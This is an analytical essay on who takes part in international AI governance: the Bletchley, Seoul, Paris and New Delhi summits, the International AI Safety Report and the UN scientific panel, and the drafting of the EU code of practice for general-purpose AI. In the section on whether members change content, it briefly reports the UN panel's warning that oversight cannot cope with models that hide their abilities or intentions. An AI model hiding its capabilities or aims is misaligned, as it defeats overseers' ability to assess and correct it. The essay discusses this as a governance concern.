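Academia and civil society were the largest category at Bletchley, but many of its 46 members were academic bodies. Seventeen were universities or parts of universities, and several others were academies or research institutes. The safety community was represented by groups including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction letters earlier that year. The ethics community was represented by groups including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. AI Now and Mozilla were on the guest list and also signed the protest letter, so the organisers did not exclude all their critics.

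But the list includes no trade unions. Lack of space does not explain this well, because the summit ended up with about 150 participants, 50% more than planned. Clifford's rule about companies is not a much better explanation, because some of the 40 industry places went to trade bodies such as techUK. A summit with room for an association of technology employers also had room for one representing technology workers. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry organisations were based in the United States.

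The critical guests did have some effect. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records calls to tackle present harms with the same energy and urgency as future ones, and a discussion of how biased data hurt women and minorities. Swali (2023) pointed out in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit* that the published programme had not mentioned gender. The main practical agreement, on testing models, came from the smaller meeting on the second day. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the US, the EU, four other governments and the UN among those expected to attend one of that meeting's sessions in person, with three Asian countries joining by video. Leading companies joined the other session.

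### Wider agendas in Seoul and Paris

The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. According to the UK government's programme, ministers would discuss energy, jobs, misinformation and bias. Cantwell-Corn, of Connected by Data, welcomed this in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024), but the participants were less diverse than at Bletchley. The number of academic and civil society organisations fell from 46 to nine, and there was still no union. The summit was deliberately small, and CSIS reports that it used the same invitation list as Bletchley, so some of the missing organisations may have chosen not to come.

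In Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), however, six South Korean groups said that civil society organisations critical of their government's AI policies were "not even invited". The groups welcomed international discussion of AI's risks, but wanted the resulting rules to come from a forum open to every country, not an "elite club". They also said that the summit's website didn't adequately explain who was taking part.

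The leaders in Seoul promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders", according to the Australian government's text of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work with civil society and others to define when a model's risks would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. CSIS found that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents by then.

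France involved more people in preparing its summit. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes, including the future of work, and reports that more than 800 people had taken part in contact groups since the previous summer. An online consultation drew 11,661 participants, who made 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, according to Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*. Make.org's *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* reports that these participants and more than 200 experts, who were consulted separately, clearly wanted robust governance of AI.

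The Paris declaration is short, and CSIS counted comparatively few concrete actions in it. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025) says that civil society groups found it extremely difficult to get tickets, that governments met behind closed doors on the second day, and that governments alone produced the final text. No one seems to have traced what the drafters did with the 649 proposals. Companies made a separate pledge on AI at work, which Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* praised for explicitly covering data workers' rights.

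The safety community also felt shut out of the Paris summit. CSIS describes extreme disappointment among organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase that unions and rights groups had used about Bletchley. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also regretted a lost opportunity, but they meant the chance to challenge the idea that bigger AI is better.

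### Open doors in New Delhi

India's summit was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and the first in a Global Majority country. (The Global Majority are the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.) It had 600,000 recorded participants, several thousand times as many as Bletchley. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, wrote in the Deccan Herald that students had been brought in to raise the figures.

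*India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), published the day before the summit opened, analysed the summit's 793 public events. Government bodies, including state IT departments, had helped to organise about 40% of them (roughly 317), and multinational companies and industry associations were responsible for another 35% (roughly 278). That left about 200 events for everyone else.

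Two hundred events is far more than the whole Bletchley programme, and a government would be expected to help organise many sessions at its own summit. Gupta, who founded an Indian digital rights group, has stronger evidence from the top level of the programme, where chief executives had a round table and leaders had a plenary, but labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had nothing of similar standing. He also searched the agenda for keywords and found that "bias", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. He calls this check rough, and a session can deal with bias without naming it in the title.

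A meeting can be open to visitors but have a closed agenda. Open registration determines who can listen, but by then the organisers have already picked the themes, assigned the large rooms and decided who will speak when heads of government are present. A tenants' group might get a room and explain to 50 people how screening software rejects applicants. If no minister comes, and no one is responsible for passing the group's points to the people drafting the declaration, the session will not affect the text. Adding events can make this worse. With 793 events in five days, or about 160 a day, any official could hear only a tiny fraction of them.

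The difference was clearest on the fourth day. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society groups could not attend the prime minister's speech to heads of state and senior executives. Tennison says that day's programme also excluded most other attendees. Alanoca and Okolo describe a panel on which Alondra Nelson, co-author of the 2023 editorial about who sets the terms of AI safety, pointed out this exclusion. It was the summit's only all-women panel, and the organisers had put it in the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Nelson also noted that the summit's dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

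The organisers still have a reasonable case, partly because a government that invites the public is easier to accuse of ignoring visitors than one that keeps them out. Hickok and colleagues, who criticise the result, credit India with setting up working groups and publishing their output, accrediting preparatory events run by others, and including civil society sessions in the main programme. They also think India moved the discussion towards what Global Majority countries need, such as access to computing power and tools that suit local conditions.

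### African governments and the New Delhi declaration

Rwanda co-chaired one of the working groups, but few African leaders came. In *India AI Impact Summit*, Nalwoga counts two heads of state, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from four other countries. Eleven African countries endorsed the declaration. She suggests that organisers consulted Africans too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities, and says that African civil society, academics and business leaders were largely sidelined.

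Nalwoga compares the eleven African countries with 92 that attended, though 92 is probably the number that signed. Either way, they make up 12%. In Seoul, three of the 27 countries behind the ministerial statement were African, or 11%. Holding the summit in the Global South therefore brought in more African governments but did not noticeably increase their share of the group. Nalwoga's explanations may be right, but she also mentions that African governments have little money to attend such meetings, which could explain the low turnout even if they liked the agenda.

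### The events next door

People who could not get into the summits, or could not get a hearing there, held their own events nearby. A programme called the AI Fringe ran alongside the Bletchley summit. Connected by Data organised a People's Panel of 11 members of the public, who followed the main Fringe events and made recommendations. In Paris, unions held what VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) calls a "counter-summit", less than a kilometre from the official venue. Sandrine Larizza, a union representative at the French employment service, said AI was being used to make staff work faster while they met fewer of the needs of the unemployed.

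The Paris summit had about 100 side events. One was a symposium on participatory AI research, which its organisers repeated in New Delhi. Hickok and colleagues' own event there brought together more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments.

Participants in the side events choose the subjects but do not take the decisions, the reverse of the main summit. These events may also reduce the pressure on hosts, who can point to how active they are. Alanoca and Okolo see more value in them. They think the side events, including AI Safety Connect, have become established places for both the ethics and safety communities as the official programme has narrowed. If the two communities now meet at the same events, losing influence over the main agenda may have brought them somewhat closer together.

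### Did the safety agenda keep people out?

Many critics of Bletchley linked the choice of guests to the choice of risks. The link is plausible because, once the organisers had defined the subject as misuse and loss of control, an expert on biological weapons seemed relevant and a union official did not. The government made the same distinction when it argued that other bodies should deal with job losses.

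The exclusion of civil society did not ease as the summits changed their focus from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact", which suggests that the safety agenda was not its main cause. Seoul covered a wider range of risks, but the share of participants from academia and civil society halved. Paris made the future of work an official theme, yet unions still felt the need for a counter-summit. After New Delhi, Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* said that serious engagement with civil society and affected communities had been "woefully absent from the start".

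The New Delhi summit is the best test of whether changing the topic gives the people affected more control, because safety there had come to mean much of what the Bletchley letter asked for. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) disputes the idea that safety had dropped off the agenda. It reports that people talked less about human annihilation and more about harms for which there is already evidence, including harms to language, culture, inclusion and jobs. But it also notes that many of the top sessions were for "the few". The people affected had not gained any more control from the change of topic.

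Four summits are too few to isolate a cause, especially as the hosts, the size of the meetings and the American president all changed. But a better explanation would have to involve something that stayed the same, such as the desire of leaders and executives to meet privately. A month before New Delhi, the AI Now Institute wrote that the second day had consistently been for closed talks between government and industry, with very few civil society participants. Hosts also have reasons to please companies. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments around its summit, and DFRLab compares hosting a summit to hosting the Olympics, which countries do for prestige even when it doesn't pay.

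Hickok and colleagues blame the exclusion on the lack of permanent rules. The summits have no secretariat, no standard way to submit evidence and no system for checking whether governments kept earlier promises. Each host starts again, often late, and outside groups can only react. The safety agenda probably affected which harms came up at Bletchley and which experts seemed qualified to discuss them, but it does not explain why exclusion continued after safety was no longer the main focus.

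### Whether a small meeting gets more done

Tennison's organisation helped coordinate the letter against Bletchley, but she now considers that summit the closest the series has come to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies, an awkward conclusion for advocates of wider participation. She adds that the summit brought AI's advocates face to face with their critics, and that the few civil society guests visibly influenced the chair's summary.

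The outcomes partly support her view. At Bletchley, several governments and leading companies agreed that states should have a role in testing new models before release. The UK and US announced AI safety institutes, and countries backed an international scientific report on AI risk. The Seoul meeting, also small, produced a network of such institutes and safety commitments from 16 companies. The two large summits produced nothing as specific on safety. CSIS says having more than 100 countries in Paris made agreement much harder.

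The summits differed in more than size. By the time of the Paris summit the Trump administration had taken office, and it objected to the declaration's language on multilateral cooperation and inclusivity, an objection that a shorter guest list would not have changed. The US did sign in New Delhi, at the largest summit of all, though the declaration there was voluntary and, according to Hickok and colleagues, weak on human rights. Bletchley's commitments were also voluntary, and governments undertook to develop testing "depending on their circumstances". AI Now warns that promises like these can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before.

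A small group of companies and governments may find it easier to promise tests for biological weapons than limits on dismissing workers by algorithm, partly because nobody in the room loses much from the tests. Adding unions might have slowed agreement, or might have led to commitments on a subject the others were happy to avoid. But the Bletchley meeting reached an agreement even though it included China and the US, as well as companies that compete fiercely. One or two union representatives would not have made a meeting of 150 people much larger.

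### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It was confirmed as host only during the New Delhi meeting. In March 2026, Hickok and colleagues wrote that the United Arab Emirates had announced it would co-host the Geneva summit and hold its own in 2028, but that this was unconfirmed.

Tennison hopes that Switzerland's experience of direct democracy will lead it to champion the public's views. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society groups to help design the agenda, and dates that do not exclude people from some regions. They also want financial help for participants, because Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and many people from the Global Majority would need visas. They are also wary of the city's record, because the UN's telecommunications agency already holds a yearly AI summit there, and almost half of the speakers in 2025 came from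 technology companies.

Hickok and colleagues go further and propose that governments, companies and civil society deliberate in the same sessions, under procedures borrowed from older internet governance forums. This would have to be arranged before the programme is fixed. Tennison warns that if the Swiss plan as late as previous hosts did, there will again be no place for outsiders to negotiate.

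## Who writes the international scientific reports on AI risk

The governments at Bletchley Park also asked for a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and the UN has since created a panel with a similar job. Neither group of scientists can make rules. But most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so they depend on others to tell them what could go wrong.

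### How each body chooses its authors

Yoshua Bengio chairs the older series. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, came out in February 2026. The UK government commissioned it, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a Canadian research institute Bengio founded. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report, and the writing team decides its content. Bengio and colleagues mention no open call for writers in their account of the process.

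Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback. Canada chose its chief science adviser and Brazil a computing professor, according to a UK government notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In the notice, the government promised nominees from all 30 nations invited to the Bletchley summit, but the United States is not among the 29.

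Outside specialists read early drafts. Companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the advisory panel then comment on a fuller draft, and the writers adopt their suggestions "where appropriate". The acknowledgements list 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 30 from civil society. The 30 include NASSCOM, which represents Indian technology companies, but no trade union. Five of the 30 also employ one of the report's writers.

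The UN recruited more openly for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN's *FAQ* reports that a public call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 people, weighing expertise, discipline, geography, gender and government nominations, with at most two members of any nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

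The drafting was less open. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) worked on its first report for three months, in one three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings, and published it in July. Members may consult outside experts informally, and the UN cannot review or veto their findings. The panel describes no outside review of the draft and presents wider consultation as a later step. A rights group therefore had a better chance of joining the UN panel than of joining the Safety Report's writing team, but a worse chance of commenting on the panel's draft than on the Safety Report's.

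### Who the authors are

The table groups the Safety Report's 34 writers, including Bengio, by the location of their first listed institution. It groups advisory panel members by the country that nominated them and UN panel members by nationality, and places Türkiye in Asia.

| Region | Safety Report writers | Countries nominating advisers | UN panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0 | 3 | 8 |
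| Asia and the Middle East | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Europe | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| United States and Canada | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Oceania | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Location unclear | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 29 | 40 |

Of the Safety Report's 34 writers, 22 are affiliated with American or British institutions. Most of the report's geographical variety is among its advisers, whose role Arnstein would have called placation. But counting the writers by institution and UN panel members by home country exaggerates the contrast between the two groups, because a panel member may work abroad. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, counts towards Burkina Faso, but he listed the University of Luxembourg as his affiliation on a 2025 paper.

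Of the 34 writers, 19 work at universities or academic research institutes, 12 at other research or policy organisations, and one at a British government research agency. The other two are independent. None lists a major AI company as an affiliation. CTV News reported that the UN panel does include company staff, such as Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Tadesse is one of the panel's eight Africans.

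The UN panel has 19 women and 21 men, while the Safety Report gives no figures for gender. Neither gives a count by discipline, though the UN sorts its members' backgrounds into core technical AI, applied AI and safety, and policy and ethics.

The UN panel's funding raises another question about its independence. Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. These links are a good reason for clear rules on conflicts of interest, though they do not prove that anyone softened a finding, and the panel says bluntly that few companies control advanced AI.

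### Which harms each mandate admits

The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, and in 2026 it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems. The UN panel's remit is much wider and includes benefits as well as risks, but the General Assembly limited it to non-military uses.

| Harm | Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's first report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Covered | Covered, except for military uses |
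| Loss of control over AI systems | Covered | Covered |
| Effects on jobs | Covered | Covered |
| Bias, privacy, environmental damage | Dropped after the 2025 edition | Covered |
| Harm to children | No section of its own | Covered |
| Poor performance in most languages | No section of its own | Covered |
| Military AI | No section of its own | Excluded |

Bengio says the focus is narrower because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high and because the UN panel can deal with broader concerns. This division of work is sensible, but the UN panel had not yet met when the Safety Report came out. A government that reads only the Safety Report will learn little about biased welfare software.

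### The countries outside AI governance

The idea for the UN panel came from an earlier group of UN advisers. Their 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley declaration. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them, while seven countries were party to all. The UN panel repeats the figure of 118, citing a 2025 UN report on technology, but describes these countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That is a stronger claim, since a country can join a discussion without signing anything.

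The number has fallen since. If 118 of the UN's 193 members were not party to any agreement, that left 75 that were. More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, so at least 15 or so of them must have come from the 118.

All UN members can also now take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created together with the panel. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society first met for the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The panel presents its findings there. But the Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce anything, so it mostly gives previously excluded countries a chance to be heard rather than power over decisions.

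### Risks that look different from Africa

Regional seats matter more if the risks differ by region. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, argue that they do. They do not reject the safety community's framework. They call the 2025 Safety Report the "gold standard" and use its three categories of risk, but fill them with different examples:

- **Misuse.** Governments that tolerate little opposition can use facial recognition against their critics. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and steal mobile money.
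- **Malfunction.** Models trained mostly on Western data may fail in African settings, and a power cut can shut down a diagnostic tool while a clinic is using it.
- **Systemic risk.** Automation threatens call centres and other outsourced work, which Kenya and Ghana have courted as a route to development. Demand for new AI hardware adds to the electronic waste that reaches dumps such as Agbogbloshie in Accra.

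They also worry about African governments' dependence on American and Chinese companies for computing power. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which also makes it hard for its researchers to test advanced models themselves.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. One example, attacks on health workers during the 2018 Ebola outbreak, predates today's AI tools. On jobs, Segun and colleagues cite a telecoms company's chatbot but do not say how many people it replaced. Their case that African countries are exposed in particular ways is stronger than their case that the damage has already happened.

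An index they cite found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, though it stopped collecting data in November 2023. Their plan has five points:

1. Base AI safety policy on human rights, with affected communities taking part in decisions about how people design and use AI.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute to test models and study risks on the continent.
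3. Teach the public, from schoolchildren to policymakers, about AI and its risks.
4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

Most of this would build expertise in Africa rather than win seats elsewhere, although the institute would also argue for African priorities abroad. The first point is meant to protect vulnerable people from economic harm, but none of the points deals specifically with lost jobs.

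### Whether members change the content

Loss of control is a good test of whether who writes a report affects its content, because it is the safety community's central fear. The Safety Report gives it about eight pages. The UN panel, whose members come from 37 countries, gives it only a few paragraphs but still treats it as serious. The panel warns that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot cope with models that hide their abilities or intentions.

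However, the two bodies are not independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, two of its other members were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, had different priorities from Bengio when the panel's report came out. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio on deceptive AI and catastrophic harm. It quotes Ressa on the forces driving AI, and she does not expect those forces to deliver the technology's benefits.

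Segun and colleagues use "loss of control" differently, to cover mercenaries who use AI without oversight and armed groups that might capture AI-enabled weapons. The UN panel could not examine these military risks, whoever its members were, because its mandate excludes them.

The UN panel's coverage of labour is more mixed. It reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Denmark. It cautions that most research covers rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. One would hope for this caution from a more representative panel. Yet its report does not discuss outsourcing, even though Bissyandé co-wrote the African agenda. The report mentions data workers only indirectly, by listing data annotation as part of a supply chain that needs more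 study. None of the nine UN staff who served as rapporteurs came from the International Labour Organization.

Members' influence is easiest to see in the panel's discussion of neglected languages. It relies heavily on a paper that one member, Anna Korhonen, co-wrote, and it also cites a study of African languages led by another, Tuka Alhanai. Members seem to bring in subjects they have researched, which mainly helps groups whose problems already interest a panel member.

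The mandate probably matters more than the members. Bengio chaired both editions of the Safety Report, but the second dropped bias, privacy and environmental damage because of a decision about its focus.

### Expertise and the choice of questions

Choosing authors by expertise alone is easiest to justify for technical questions, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. This approach can still include dissenters. The Safety Report's writers include Sayash Kapoor, who sees AI as a normal technology, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson were senior advisers.

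Political involvement can also slow an assessment down or damage its credibility. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, discusses this problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to produce its reports, and an AI report that took that long would describe obsolete systems. Governments also approve the climate panel's summaries, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. In the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence it.

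The reply is that choosing the questions is not a technical matter. Specialists can measure how often translation software makes mistakes, but someone has to decide which languages to test. The UN panel reports that software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak. Experts who tested only widely spoken languages could miss that error even if their tests were flawless.

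Both bodies also summarise existing research, so they can report a harm that nobody has studied only as a gap in that research. Oweke points out that industry funds much AI research, which favours commercial uses over effects on society. Even a fair selection of experts would not correct that bias in the research they review.

One compromise is to follow the climate panel, where governments help set the questions and scientists assess the evidence. But governments may not ask the questions that affected groups want answered. A government that uses facial recognition against its opponents, a use Segun and colleagues fear, might prefer a panel that did not ask about surveillance. Unions, patients and data workers would therefore need their own way to propose questions.

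The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could still create one, because the resolution that established it left its working methods vague. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, it plans to hold consultations before its next annual report, which will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. It also plans shorter briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety, financial markets and space. Labour is not on the list, though the panel says it may add other subjects.

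## How the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted

The European Union has gone further than the two scientific panels, with a code of practice that lists risks for developers of the most capable AI models to assess. Bengio was again involved, as one of the thirteen experts who led the drafting, and rights groups also took part. The first two drafts listed discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control, but the third moved it to a list with weaker requirements.

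### The code's legal role

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI, the companies that develop models able to do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

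Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Relevant effects include harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The code's drafters had to decide which risks meet this definition, a question on which people can disagree in good faith.

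Signing the code is voluntary. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promises signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Article 56 of the EU AI Act sets out who may help write a code of practice. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, "may invite" providers and national authorities to participate in the drafting. Civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". The AI Office must aim to ensure that the code takes account of the needs of all interested parties, "including affected persons". But the article gives no procedure for finding or consulting affected persons, so the AI Office could decide for itself what they needed.

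### From September 2024 to July 2025

The Commission appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. In a statement on the website *AI Act Documents*, the chairs of those three groups describe themselves as independent experts with experience in "industry, academia, and policymaking".

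By most accounts, about 1,000 participants could comment. That figure probably counts people rather than organisations, because campaigners who investigated the process found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 to a survey on the first draft and 336 to a survey on the second.

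The timetable was hard on small organisations. The second draft came out in December 2024, and participants had until 15 January to send written comments. The European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* lists the risk assessment group's meeting for that same day and the governance group's for the day after. This left participants little or no time to use what they learned at those meetings in their written comments. Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the third draft, due in the week of 17 February 2025, appeared on 11 March. Participants then had until the end of the month to send their final comments.

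The Commission missed the Act's 2 May deadline for the finished code. It published the final text on 10 July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, about three weeks before the Act's rules for general-purpose AI took effect.

### Who could speak to the chairs

The fullest account of the drafting is *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, published in April 2025 before the code was finished. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying. They relied on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous.

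They found that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the organisations invited to these workshops. The other 350 or so organisations could attend working group meetings and large plenary sessions, but could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions beforehand through the online tool Slido, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said that participants could otherwise react only with emojis.

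Participants also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards. The council later repeated its complaint publicly in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), calling the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

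Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one after the third draft. According to van der Geest, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues) published in December 2024. They list "provider workshops" among the main features of the process and plan to use feedback from them in the next draft, but they mention no workshop for anyone else. The draft therefore confirms the most important difference in access, though not the details about muted microphones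 and emojis.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". By headcount this was true. If the workshops had about 30 invited organisations and 350 others took part elsewhere, providers were outnumbered by more than ten to one. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, went further and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". But most participants could not speak in the meetings, so their numbers mattered little.

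There is a good case for hearing providers separately. They know which tests they can run and what the tests would cost, and people who have never built a large model might demand a measurement nobody knows how to make. Providers also had to be willing to sign the code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. These arguments justify the provider workshops, but they do not explain why other participants waited so long for a workshop or why, according to the investigation's sources, the AI Office never sent them the minutes it had promised.

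The imbalance may have grown towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (30 June 2025) that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process was closing.

### Discrimination and loss of control in each draft

The main dispute in the safety part of the code was over which risks every signatory would have to assess. Two of these risks, large-scale illegal discrimination and loss of control, are easy to follow from draft to draft.

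| Text | Discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks | One of six systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five risks that signatories must treat as systemic | One of the same five, under the name "loss of human oversight" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a separate list "for potential consideration" | Still on the mandatory list |
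| Final code, July 2025 | An example to draw on when listing possible risks | One of four risks that signatories must always assess |

Mondaq's legal summary, *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice*, lists the six risks in the first draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wanted the entry on discrimination to be broader. In its comments on the draft, CDT (2024) argued that there was already evidence of serious bias in general-purpose models, that companies would probably use these models in many kinds of decision, and that the words "large-scale" were unnecessary. It also criticised the drafters for giving theoretical risks extra weight because the possible harm was catastrophic.

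The chairs kept the words "large-scale" and "illegal" in the second draft's description of discrimination risk. They gave the example of models being widely used in important automated decisions, which could lead to illegal discrimination against large numbers of people. They also added a category of risks that signatories only had to consider, including privacy violations and surveillance.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies asked, in identical words, for discrimination to move to the optional list. It moved there in the third draft, under which signatories would have to consider it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. "But what is foreseeable?" asked van der Geest, who expected providers to decide that for themselves.

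The change came after the second draft, which still has discrimination among the risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) dates the change to the second draft itself, which would mean that the two companies' comments on that draft could not have caused it.

Civil society participants protested in a joint letter, which CDT (2025) published. They pointed out that an optional list would also weaken other parts of the code. Outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had chosen, and providers could refuse to give European companies that build on their models any information about the others. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the working groups, objected that the third draft moved further from the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights. Eight current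 and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern".

### What signatories must assess

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways for a risk to enter a company's assessment. Four risks are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For everything else, the company lists risks that might be systemic, studies each one, and decides which are. The examples it has to draw on include non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and public mental health.

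| Step | Loss of control | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the risk as systemic | Always | Only if the company's own analysis finds that it is |
| Write scenarios, test the model, estimate probability and severity | Always | Only if the company has found it to be systemic |
| Set a limit | Measurable levels of risk | If systemic, measurable levels or other suitable criteria |
| Use independent outside evaluators | Yes, with exceptions | If systemic, yes, with the same exceptions |
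| Report to the AI Office | Results of the assessment | How the company went through the wider list, plus results if systemic |

A signatory therefore has to consider discrimination, and has to describe to the AI Office how it identified its systemic risks. The code also lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that could give rise to a systemic risk. This is somewhat firmer than the third draft's "potential consideration". The protests may have helped, although the chairs also rearranged the whole list. The company still makes the decision that determines whether any testing follows.

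Suppose a company's model was used last year to screen 20,000 applicants for flats and wrongly marked down 10% of them because of their foreign names. This year's model has an error rate of 8%. The company could conclude that the bias is not specific to advanced capabilities, since the older model was worse, and leave it out of the full assessment. But because the new model is much better at other tasks, rental agencies now use it to screen a million applicants, and the number wrongly marked down has risen from 2,000 to 80,000. It is unclear from the Act's wording whether that increase makes the risk "specific to" the model's capabilities.

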